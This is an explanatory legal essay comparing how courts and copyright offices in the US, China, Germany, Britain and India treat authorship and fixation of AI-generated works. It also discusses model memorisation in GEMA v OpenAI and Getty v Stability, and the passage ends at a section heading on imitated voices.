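The Office replied that Pollock did more than imagine a painting. He chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and he made each one with his own body. The photographer with the tripod likewise chose the place and framed the scene, leaving only the fox to chance. The Office concluded that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

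That distinction is sensible, though it makes the owl pitchers slightly less decisive than the government suggests. Different results from the same prompt are good evidence that the prompt did not determine the image, but the variation does not cause the user's lack of control. Even a system that always gave the same pitcher for the same words would not make the user the pitcher's author.

Allen also relied on the 1951 remark about the copyist and the clap of thunder. The government calls it a passing comment and reads it as covering accidents in a person's own work, such as a slip of the copyist's hand. Allen conceded in his motion that picking up one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner, which is close to conceding that choosing among finished images is not authorship.

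The Copyright Office compares revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control. A commentary in the National Law Review objects that many artists work in much the same way, making small random marks and building the ones they like into the piece. The dice comparison holds if each attempt starts afresh, but not if it builds on the last one, as a painter builds on earlier layers.

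The government says that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced the 624th, and that he could only accept a whole image or try again. This seems slightly overstated, because by the government's own account the variations feature produced new images resembling the one he had picked. He could therefore steer loosely towards a composition, but choosing the nearest of four pictures gave him far less control than deciding where each figure stands.

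The government added that the case does not concern the models released since early 2025, which can edit an existing picture on request in plain English. The 2025 report was also cautious, basing its conclusion about prompts on "current generally available technology" and allowing that systems might someday give users so much control that the machine's part became mechanical. A user who can now say "move the lamp to the left and leave everything else alone", and get exactly that, has determined where the lamp is. So even a clear win for the government in Colorado might have little bearing on how people make pictures in 2026. The control test could survive even as its best-known conclusion, that prompts alone are not enough, gradually stops being true.

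### One picture made four ways

Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of a lighthouse keeper playing chess with a heron during a storm, and a souvenir company later prints it on mugs without asking her.

If she types one sentence and takes the first result, she cannot register any copyright in the picture, and the company owes her nothing. A long, inventive prompt might be protected by copyright as a piece of writing, but that would only stop people from copying her words, not the image. One ordinary sentence is unlikely to qualify.

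If a person types 400 prompts over a month and picks the best result, the US Copyright Office still denies her copyright in the image. Allen is in this situation, which will change only if he wins his case or the Office decides that newer models give users more control. Some Chinese courts have been readier to treat this kind of prompting as authorship. She could still publish forty of the rejected images in a book and own the copyright in their choice and order, but a company could lawfully use any one of them.

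If she first draws the scene in pencil, with the keeper hunched over the board and the heron's neck bent across it, and then has a model render it as an oil painting, she can register the parts of her drawing that remain visible in the picture. She must disclaim the colours, the brushwork and whatever the model did with the storm. The mugs copy the whole picture, including her composition, so she has a claim against the company, but she would have none against someone who copied only the stormy sky.

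If she reworks a generated image region by region, making the heron smaller, moving the lamp, replacing the window and trying several chessboards, she is doing what Keirsey did. Barnes & Thornburg's *Copyright Office Says AI-Generated Works Based on Text Prompts Are Not Protected* notes that the Office decides such cases one at a time, so two or three small changes might not be enough. With about thirty deliberate changes, she could probably register the arrangement and disclaim the individual pieces. She could stop the mugs, because they copy the whole arrangement, but a rival could cut out the heron and use it.

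She would be wise to keep the pencil drawing or a recording of the edits. The finished picture might look the same in all four cases, so without some record of how she made it, she would have trouble showing which parts were hers.

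## Authorship of generated work outside the United States

Under the US Copyright Office's test, which requires control over the picture, the illustrator who typed 400 prompts and kept the best result owns no copyright in it. A Chinese court might well decide that she does, if she could show the creative choices she made as she worked. In Britain a one-sentence prompt might be enough, because a little-used 1988 provision gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it.

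### Li v. Liu

In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court treated the person who prompted an AI-generated image as its author, as Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* reports. Li, a Chinese social media user, generated a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion in February 2023 and posted it on the platform Xiaohongshu, tagged as AI illustration. In March, Liu cut off the platform's watermark and used the picture without permission. The court found that Liu had infringed Li's copyright. Liu had to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars, according to CIPToday's *BIC rules on copyright dispute over AI-generated image* (2023).

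According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the court was persuaded because Li had designed and refined the picture over several rounds of prompts and changes to the software settings, and had made artistic choices about the result. The court reasoned that because these inputs were original, the picture was original too (CIPLawyer, 2023). The ruling depends heavily on this inference, which the US Copyright Office rejects because it treats prompts as instructions.

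The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the finding more modestly, stating that Li had determined certain details of the image through the prompts. An American applicant who proved only that would at best hold copyright in those details. But Liu had copied the whole picture, so the Beijing court had little reason to ask which parts were Li's.

The court also argued that protection would encourage people to use AI creatively and so produce more creative works. The ruling set off a fierce debate among Chinese academics and did not bind other Chinese courts.

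### Records of the creative process

The Changshu People's Court was the second court in China to protect a generated image. The claimant, who had also altered the picture with editing software, won compensation from two businesses that had used it. The editing makes this an easier case than Li's, since even the US Copyright Office will register a person's own changes to generated material.

The Zhangjiagang People's Court, in the same province as Changshu, reached the opposite result in a dispute over butterfly-shaped chairs. It held that copyright does not cover images that a person makes solely by entering prompts, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (2025) reconciles the three rulings by reading each as a decision about how much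 human creativity the claimant had contributed. On that view, the rulings neither guarantee protection for every generated image nor ban it. This is probably right about what the judges meant, but it does not fit the rulings neatly, because Li, too, had only entered prompts and changed settings. A claimant who does the same cannot easily predict which ruling a court will follow.

The Beijing Internet Court has since made the outcome depend more openly on evidence. In a case about a picture of a cat pendant, which it announced in September 2025 after an appeal court had upheld the decision, it accepted that copyright can exist in generated images but required claimants to submit evidence of their creative effort. The court, quoted in National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025), said they must explain "their creative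 thinking, the content of their input commands" and how they selected and modified the results. The claim failed. The claimant had no original records from the AI tool and, according to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright*, offered only attempts to re-create the process during the lawsuit.

That looks odd beside *Li v Liu*, where Li's evidence included a video re-creating how the picture was made. One possible explanation is that a Stable Diffusion user who has kept the seed and settings can run the software again and get the same picture, which is good evidence of what produced it. A re-creation that yields only a similar cat shows that the claimant can generate pictures of cats, but not how they made this one.

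A lack of records may also hurt someone who uses generative AI more than it would a painter. A court can usually infer from a painting that somebody chose its composition, but a generated picture doesn't show whether its user spent a month on it or ten seconds. Jason Allen, who refused to show the US Copyright Office his 624 prompts, would probably have lost in Beijing too, although the court there is more willing to accept prompts as a basis for authorship.

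### Free and creative choices in the European Union

EU countries share a standard of originality that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed in cases that did not involve AI. In *Infopaq* (2009), a media-monitoring company stored and printed eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. The court held that copyright can protect even an extract this short if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation, which a writer achieves through the choice, order and combination of words.

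*Painer* (2011) concerned a portrait photograph. The judges said that a photographer can make "free and creative choices" about the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when taking the picture, and the developing or editing afterwards. These choices give the portrait the photographer's "personal touch". Choices dictated by technical needs or rules do not count. The standard allows the use of machines, since nobody in *Painer* saw the camera's role as a problem, but it does not cover a work without a human author.

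In *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the Munich District Court applied the standard to three logos. This was the first German ruling on a prompter's claim to authorship, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author*. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, about song lyrics inside a model, came from a different Munich court. The claimant had generated the logos for his website, and an acquaintance had copied them onto his own site. The two men had argued beforehand about whether copyright covers AI output, and the claimant had warned that he would sue. The judge suspected that the lawsuit was partly an academic exercise but could not show that it was entirely one.

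The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who carves a statue step by step and checks each stage against the idea in his mind. The court accepted that prompting, even over many rounds, could in principle make someone an author. But the creative elements in the prompts must "dominate the output", so that the object as a whole counts as the prompter's own creation, and the claimant had to prove that they did.

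The laptop logo, which showed a book floating in front of a screen, came from a two-line request for something "simple but unusual". The court found no creative decisions in it.

The claimant had put much more effort into the second logo, an envelope in front of a building with columns. His prompt was up to 1,700 characters long, and he had tested it. But much of it asked for qualities without describing visible features, as in "distinctly original, with clear evidence of creative interpretation", which seems to have been written with a judge in mind. Where the prompt did mention visible features, it gave the model a choice, such as waves, rays or concentric circles, or navy blue and any other colours the model thought suitable. The court compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer and said that the time he had spent was irrelevant.

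His strongest claim concerned the third logo, a handshake with a ringing bell. He had picked one of four suggestions and then revised it repeatedly. To represent diversity, he asked for one hand to have darker skin and a suit sleeve and the other to have lighter skin and no sleeve. The court agreed that such instructions somewhat influenced individual features, but held that the model had given those features their basic form. It dismissed other requests, including one to "make the bell look more artistic", as corrections of obvious mistakes or as open-ended.

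The ruling on the handshake is harder to defend than the other two. A photographer who decides that two people of different skin colours should shake hands, one in a suit and one not, makes the kind of choice that counted in *Painer*. But the photographer also decides how the hands meet and how the light falls on them, while the Munich claimant left most of that to the model. The court could perhaps have protected the few features he had decided, as the US Copyright Office protects parts of a work, but it considered only the logo as a whole, which was also what he had claimed. The court took its test from German legal commentators, not from a Court of Justice ruling on generated work, and the Munich District Court is a local court whose decisions do not bind other courts.

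### Section 9(3) in Britain

In the United Kingdom, when a computer generates a text, tune or picture that has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for it as the author. Copyright in such works lasts 50 years from creation. The UK Government believes that when someone uses a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt.

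Parliament wanted to encourage investment. Lord Young, the minister responsible, called the law the first in the world to deal specifically with the arrival of artificial intelligence. The drafters were also thinking of weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists). These were expensive to produce and did not clearly qualify for copyright.

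Section 9(3) covers only original works, and the meaning of "original" has changed since 1988. British courts adopted the EU standard and kept it after Britain left the EU. In *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal required a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. A claimant who relies on section 9(3) therefore has to show that the work had no human author and that it expresses its author's creative choices. If both requirements are taken literally, no work can meet them. The government thinks a court would probably avoid that conclusion, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect, but it admits that no case explains how a wholly machine-made work could be original.

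Ministers have been moving towards repeal. In the consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, they said they would prefer to remove the protection unless responses showed that it did some good. Of the online respondents who addressed the question, 78 per cent opposed keeping it. This is weak evidence about the law's value, since most responses came from the creative industries and many followed template letters. AI companies did not defend the provision either, which is stronger evidence. OpenAI said it claimed no copyright in outputs and would be unaffected. However, about a third of respondents said how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41 per cent of those expected some harm, most often because it would cause confusion.

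In March 2026 the government proposed removing section 9(3) if no evidence of its value appears, and said it would keep monitoring its use in the meantime. The IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* describes this as a review with a preference for removal, and RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* calls removal likely. The economic argument is that generated works now cost so little to produce that nobody needs a legal monopoly as an incentive, and that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without any such provision. The Beijing Internet Court had used incentives to argue for protection, but only for people who put creative effort into using a model. The British proposal would still protect those people, along with sound recordings and films, which qualify in Britain without any creativity. Text and images generated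 with little effort would lose protection.

### Thaler's picture in India

India has had a provision much like the British one since 1994. Under it, whoever causes a computer-generated work to come into being is its author. In 2022, Stephen Thaler applied in India to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture that American officials and courts refused to protect. He named his system DABUS as the author, whereas his American application had named the Creativity Machine.

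The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), which the registrar Unnat Pandit issued on 31 August, accepts that the picture is original and identifies Thaler as the person who caused it to be created. The office had first objected that originality requires human intellectual effort. After several hearings, Pandit treated originality and authorship as separate questions. He found the picture original because nobody had shown that it copied an earlier work, and because its arrangement of colours and forms was neither commonplace nor mechanically predetermined. He held that its author did not need to have chosen those colours and forms.

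Pandit also asked Thaler whether DABUS had designed and trained itself. It had not, since Thaler had built and configured the system, fed it photographs he had taken, selected its thesaurus entries and sentences, and started the process that led to the picture. Owning or building the machine would not have been enough for authorship, because the author's acts must relate to the particular work, as Thaler's did here.

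Pandit nevertheless rejected the application because it still named DABUS as author and Thaler as owner, and a machine that cannot own a copyright cannot transfer one. He had offered to let Thaler name himself as author, but Thaler would agree only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator. Thaler objected that naming him alone would give a person full credit for a picture he had not directly created and perhaps could not have made. Thaler has appealed, and the Delhi High Court asked the office to respond on 26 November 2026, with a hearing due in March 2027, as Thyagarajan reported in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

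The Indian order reached the opposite result from the American case, but on different facts. Thaler had told the US Copyright Office that no human contributed, and the American judges held him to that statement, while the Indian office questioned him and used his answers. The legal tests also differ. Under the control test, his photographs would help him only if some part of them remained visible in the picture.

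Pandit's weakest support comes from American cases. He cited the Sarony decision and a later case about a consultant on the film *Malcolm X* for the idea that the author is the "effective cause" or "mastermind" of a work. Sarony is a poor comparison for Thaler, because Sarony had arranged what the viewer sees and Thaler insisted that he himself had not. Pandit did say that he used these cases only as illustrations and based his conclusion on the Indian statute, which supports it much better. His reading of originality could also make section 9(3) workable in Britain, but a British court would first have to explain why the Court of Appeal's human standard of originality does not apply to computer-generated works.

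### The laptop logo in other countries

The Munich case over a laptop logo made with a two-line prompt is useful for comparing countries because what the claimant did is clear. He would lose in the United States, because two lines of prompt determine almost nothing about a picture. He would very probably lose in China as well, since even the Beijing court looks for evidence of refinement and choice.

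In Britain he could argue that nobody authored the logo and that he made the arrangements for it. The less creative his prompt was, the stronger the first part of that argument. He would still have to meet the originality requirement. In India he could say that his prompt caused this particular logo, but unlike Thaler he neither built the system nor supplied it with material. MLex points out that the Indian order does not make clear to businesses using other companies' AI tools when prompting, selecting and editing amount to authorship.

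These tests also call for different evidence. An account log showing who typed the prompt may be enough to prove who made the arrangements, though others, such as an employer or the company that built the system, could make rival claims. Proving creative choices takes records made at the time, which the cat pendant claimant did not have. Records alone don't prove control, or the dominance that the Munich court required. The logo claimant handed over his prompts, and they were the main evidence against him. If Parliament repeals section 9(3), British claimants will also have to prove creative choices, and a two-line prompt will fail for the same reason it failed in Munich.

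## When generated output, or a model itself, counts as a fixed copy

Unlike the pictures in the Beijing and Munich cases, an AI agent's sales pitch may leave no record once the customer hangs up. US copyright covers only works that someone has fixed in a physical or digital medium. Fixation also limits what counts as infringement, because the Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed. It therefore affects whether the company could own the pitch and whether the agent would be copying someone's poem by reciting it. Far more money depends on whether a model that can produce a song's lyrics is itself a copy of the song, which also turns on fixation.

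### Piano rolls

In 1902 Americans had between 70,000 and 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made at least a million perforated paper rolls for them. Air passing through the holes sounded the notes. The publisher of "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe" sued the Apollo Company, which sold rolls of both songs. Cronin explains in *Musical Works in Dispute* that the publisher feared for its profits from sheet music. It argued that music is meant for the ear as writing is for the eye, so the law should protect a melody however someone records it.

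The Supreme Court disagreed in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). It defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as music, though some witnesses thought it might be possible with great patience. The justices concluded that a roll was part of a machine. They worried that the publisher's argument would also outlaw music boxes and phonograph records. They conceded that roll makers were using the music without paying, but said this was a matter for Congress.

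A record therefore counted as a copy only if people, not just machines, could read it. Justice Holmes accepted the result because so many earlier decisions supported it, but he thought it gave copyright too little scope. In his view, copyright protects a new arrangement of sounds, and in principle anything that mechanically reproduces that arrangement ought to count as a copy.

### How Congress answered

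Congress gave composers a right over mechanical reproduction in 1909, but limited it with a compulsory licence. Once a composer let one manufacturer make rolls or records of a song, any other manufacturer could do the same by paying two cents for each roll or record. Lawmakers added the licence because they feared a monopoly. The Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, had already signed exclusive agreements with many publishers. Congress had not said that a roll was a copy, however, and the Court's definition survived until the Copyright Act of 1976 took effect in 1978.

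The 1976 Act dropped the requirement that people be able to read a copy unaided. A copy can now be any object from which people can perceive the work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". According to the House committee's report, this wording was meant to get rid of distinctions derived from *White-Smith*. A piano roll, a disc and a memory chip all qualify.

The Act's definition of "fixed" has three parts. The first is embodiment, meaning that a physical object must hold the work. A song that someone sings without recording it or writing it down is not embodied.

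The embodiment must also be "by or under the authority of the author". If a listener secretly tapes an improvised solo, the tape does not give the musician a federal copyright in the solo. The sensible reading is that this requirement matters only for deciding whether a work has protection. Read literally, it would also mean that a pirated disc is not a copy, since a pirate never has the author's authority.

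Finally, the embodiment must be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work for "more than transitory duration". The Act does not specify a minimum time. The House committee thought the definition would exclude images shown briefly on a screen and works held only momentarily in a computer's memory.

The requirement that a work be fixed by its author or under the author's authority is hard to apply to generated output. Suppose the internet company records its agent's call with the customer. The recording lasts for years, but the US Copyright Office would say that the agent's words have no author, so nobody could have authorised their fixation in the sense the Act requires. The customer is human and may well be the author of what she said about her father and his films, if she said it with any originality. But because the company made the recording, her words are fixed under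 her authority only if she agreed to it.

### Video games

Disputes over arcade games were the first in which courts dealt with works that a machine generates anew each time. *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982) concerned Scramble, in which the player flies a spaceship over enemy territory. Stern claimed copyright in the sights and sounds, not just the code, because a rival can write a different program that produces the same display. The maker of a lookalike argued that the display could not be fixed, since the machine generated a new sequence for every player. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that no two games were alike. But the ships, the fuel depots, the terrain and the order in which they appeared stayed the same, and were all stored in the game's memory chips.

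The Third Circuit took the same view of the game Defender in *Williams Electronics v. Artic International* (1982). Artic argued that the player was a co-author of whatever appeared on the screen. It also tried to revive the piano-roll test by arguing that a chip cannot be a copy if people cannot read it. The court answered that the 1976 Act had settled that point. A year later, in another case against Artic, the Seventh Circuit compared playing a video game to changing television channels, because the player only picks among sequences the game allows.

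Like an arcade game, a generative model has a stable component, its weights, that produces a different result each time. But someone drew Scramble's spaceships, and every player saw them. Nobody wrote the sentences an AI agent will generate, and two customers may not hear any of the same ones. The game rulings protect the parts that stay constant, and freshly generated output has such parts only if somebody put them there, such as a scripted greeting or a mascot that an artist drew. The company can claim those parts, but it cannot use *Stern* to claim everything the model might generate.

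### Memory, buffers and a garden

*MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993) greatly widened what counts as a copy. Peak repaired MAI computers. When its technician switched on a customer's machine to read the error log, the machine loaded MAI's operating system from the disk into working memory. The Ninth Circuit held that this made a copy, even though switching the machine off would erase it. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the House committee's remark about momentary capture, unless several minutes in memory counts as more than momentary. Congress left the court's reasoning in place, but in 1998 it allowed people to start a computer in order to repair it.

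*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) set a limit. The cable company Cablevision planned a service that would store customers' recordings on its own servers. To run it, Cablevision had to pass every channel through buffers that held no more than 1.2 seconds of a programme before overwriting it. Television companies argued that the buffers made copies, since the whole programme eventually went through them. The Second Circuit treated embodiment and duration as separate requirements. The buffers did embody the programmes, because the system could copy from them, but each fragment lasted too short a time. The judges distinguished *MAI*, in which the software had stayed in memory for at least several minutes. They also rejected the Copyright Office's view that a fragment lasts long enough if a machine has time to copy it. (Their separate ruling on who makes the customers' recordings concerns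 responsibility.)

Suppose nobody records the internet company's call. The speech model generates audio in short pieces, and the system plays and discards each one, so under *Cartoon Network* the sound is probably never fixed. But the language model needs the text of the conversation so far to generate its next reply, so the system usually keeps that text in memory until the call ends. In a ten-minute call, the opening sentence would stay there for nearly ten minutes, which is much closer to the facts of *MAI*. A chatbot's reply likewise stays in the memory of the user's device for as long as the page is open.

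Most generated text is therefore fixed, even when nobody saves it. An agent that recited a protected poem would probably have made a copy, and the poet could claim infringement. An agent that sang a protected tune might not have made a copy if the system kept the notes for only a moment. The songwriter would then have to rely on other rights, such as the rights to perform the song publicly and to adapt it. A call to one customer may not be a public performance, but the House committee thought someone could infringe the adaptation right without fixing anything.

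*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) is the garden case that Judge Howell cited against Thaler. Chapman Kelley planted wildflowers in two large ovals in a Chicago park in 1984. The park district cut the garden back twenty years later, and he sued under a provision that protects artists' work from mutilation. The Seventh Circuit ruled against him partly because nature had determined most of what visitors saw, and partly because the garden was not fixed, since the court found its elements "alive and inherently changeable".

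The ruling on fixation is less convincing than the one on authorship. A visitor could look at the flowers for hours, which is surely more than a transitory period, and bronze statues change too. But the court had a point, because the planting did not determine how the garden would look, whereas Scramble's chips determined how its spaceships looked.

*Kelley* has little to do with a chatbot's answer, because generated text does not grow as a garden does. It could matter for a game in which a model redraws the landscape as the player walks and nothing is the same on the next visit. Such a game would be close to Scramble if designers had supplied the buildings and characters, but closer to the wildflowers if they had supplied only a prompt.

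### Song lyrics in Munich

In 1908, a model's weights would not have counted as a copy of a song, because nobody can read billions of numbers as music. Under modern law, a copy need not be readable by a person, so a court has to determine whether the weights contain the song. The answer matters most when a developer trains a model in one country and offers it in another, since the second country's courts may have no power over the copies made during training.

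GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". OpenAI argued that its models reflected statistical patterns and did not store particular texts (Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*). On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely for GEMA, but dismissed a claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)).

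The judges at LG München I compared the song lyrics with what GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced in response to simple prompts, so they did not have to find the lyrics among the models' weights. The headnotes to the court's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) set out this method. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance.

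Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of memorised tokens were often close to 100 per cent. If every token in a 100-token verse has a probability of 99 per cent, the model produces the whole verse word for word about 37 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per token, which would still be very good guessing, it does so about once in a million trillion trillion attempts. A short request that reliably produces the verse is therefore strong evidence that the weights hold it, provided that the chatbot is not looking it up online.

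The court relied on the EU's copyright directive, which covers reproduction by any means and in any form. It held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model's parameters, even if they existed there only as probabilities, and that people only needed to be able to perceive them indirectly. This holding is nearly the opposite of the piano-roll ruling.

OpenAI also invoked the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted that this covers assembling the training data, but not a copy that remains in the finished model, where it serves no further analysis. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

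*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on The IPKat, criticises the court for inferring a copy from short fragments, such as a 25-word chorus. But a model is unlikely to reproduce even 25 words by luck. If it had a 50 per cent chance of guessing each word, its chance of guessing all 25 would be about one in 33 million, though a chorus built from stock phrases is easier to guess. The shortness of a fragment seems more relevant to whether the model took enough of the song to infringe than to whether it memorised anything.

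The post also points out that memorised text is spread across many parameters, which work together and do other jobs. That doesn't rule out a copy, because a compressed file also scatters a text through data whose individual pieces make no sense on their own. The post cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per parameter, but this doesn't rule out a copy either. At that rate, a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, far more than nine songs would need.

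Its strongest point is that being able to reproduce a work is not the same as storing it. The prompt also contains information, so a user who types in most of a verse and gets the last line back has shown little about whether the weights store the verse. GEMA avoided this problem by using simple prompts.

### Photographs in London

A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, the English High Court had ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in its suit against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that any training had infringed copyright in the United Kingdom. Its remaining claim was that Stability had imported and distributed the model, which Getty argued was an "infringing copy". Under the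 1988 Act, an article made abroad is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, because the Act covers storage "in any medium" (Mason Hayes & Curran's *Getty Images v Stability AI Part II*). But she held that an infringing copy must still be a copy. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* explains that she drew on *Sony v Ball*, in which an English court treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held the copied work. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's photographs, so they were not an infringing copy.

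Her technical finding came from expert evidence that Getty did not challenge. In training, the software adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the noise. Each picture changes the weights only slightly, and others in its batch can offset this effect, so the weights change consistently only where many pictures push them the same way. Professor Brox, one of the experts, noted that the dataset was about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, some 64,000 times smaller. The dataset had more than five billion images, so there was less than one byte of weights for each.

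This proves that the model could not contain all the training pictures, but it does not show that the model contains none of them, because a picture that appears many times in the data can take up far more than its share. A&O Shearman attributes the watermarks that early versions of Stable Diffusion put on some generated pictures to memorisation. (Those watermarks also won Getty a small part of its trade mark claim.)

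Getty never tried to prove that the weights held its photographs. Farmaki, writing on a City, University of London blog, notes that Getty had no evidence of memorisation. Getty argued that it needed none because the developer had made infringing copies while making the model. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* therefore treats the finding as specific to this model and open to challenge in future cases.

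The two courts disagree less than reported. The Munich judges found that a model contained the songs, while the claimant before Justice Smith did not argue that the model contained the pictures. An English judge with evidence like GEMA's could find that a model contains a copy without contradicting her.

A file can be a copy of a photograph without directly storing its pixel values. A JPEG does not store them directly, yet everyone accepts that a JPEG of a Getty photograph is a copy of it. The experts in London stressed that the model's weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, but the better reason for the London result is that nobody had shown a way to get the photographs back out of the weights.

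### American rulings

American judges have considered the same theory mostly on motions to dismiss. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), authors claimed that Meta's Llama language models were themselves infringing adaptations of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria called the idea "nonsensical" and dismissed the claim. The authors had not alleged that a model contained their text in recoverable form.

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* did better in August 2024, when Judge William Orrick let them try to prove that Stable Diffusion contained their work. They had quoted Stability's chief executive, who said that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. His claim is much weaker evidence than Professor Brox's calculation, because no two-gigabyte file could recreate all of those images, but a plaintiff does not need strong evidence to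 survive a motion to dismiss.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models kept compressed copies of the books used to train them. He still held that the training was fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed copying, and noted that the plaintiffs did not allege that users had received infringing text. The Copyright Office's training report takes the middle position that a model's weights can be a copy if the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. An American plaintiff who proves that the weights are a copy may still lose on fair use, a defence with no general equivalent in German law.

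### The appeals

OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary. On 31 July 2026, the same chamber that had ruled against OpenAI also ruled against Suno, an American company whose system generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, reports that Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development.

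The Suno judgment extended the reasoning about memorisation from lyrics to music. Conventus Law reports that the judges also prohibited copying the songs for training in the United States, applying American law and rejecting the fair use defence. The German court therefore ruled on the training itself, which Getty had failed to get a London court to do. Suno can appeal.

The Munich chamber saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance in the OpenAI case, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). The Court of Justice may provide some anyway in a pending case about Google's Gemini. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). The judges don't have to follow the adviser's opinion, but their ruling will bind German courts.

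Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy". By then, Stability had retired every version of the model in dispute. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December.

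According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the Court of Appeal has to decide whether an article must store a copy to be an infringing copy. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable for importing a model into Britain even if the model had memorised nothing, provided that training it there would have been unlawful. That would go well beyond the Munich ruling on memorisation, which OpenAI could in principle comply with by building a model that cannot recite the nine songs.

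## Imitated voices and the law of sound recordings

A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the words and melody and another in the recording. GEMA's cases in Munich were about words and melodies. American law gives recordings a narrower right, which bars copying the recorded sounds but lets people imitate them as closely as they can.

### The freedom to imitate a recording

Congress first gave sound recordings federal copyright in 1971 because it was worried about pirates duplicating records and tapes. The House Judiciary Committee's *Prohibiting Piracy of Sound Recordings* (1971) described the bill as creating "a limited copyright". Section 114(b) of the current Copyright Act, as reproduced by Justia, sets the limits. Owners can stop others from remixing their recorded sounds or making copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds", but not from making a separate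 recording that consists entirely of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" theirs.

The source of the sounds therefore matters more than the resemblance. In *Memorandum Opinion re Jury Instructions* (1974), the judge held that re-recordings infringed despite containing small changes, which listeners could barely hear and were not meant to notice. By contrast, a band that plays a hit note for note in its own studio owes the record company nothing, however hard the two versions are to tell apart. It owes a fee only to the songwriter, under a compulsory licence like the one Congress created for piano rolls.

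For decades, imitating a singer's voice on a record was slow and expensive. A company that wanted a record to sound like Elvis Presley's had to find a singer who could imitate him, then pay for musicians and a studio. Few singers could do this, and each could make only a limited number of records.

A song generated by a model trained on recordings is harder to classify. The developer copies the recordings to train the model, but the finished song, like the band's version, need not contain any piece of them. The band, however, produced the sounds with its own voices and instruments, while the developer got the model to produce them by adjusting its weights to fit the recordings. Congress had no reason in 1971 to consider whether such a song is "an independent fixation" (a separately made recording). Learning from the originals can't be enough to disqualify it, since every impressionist does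 that too.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

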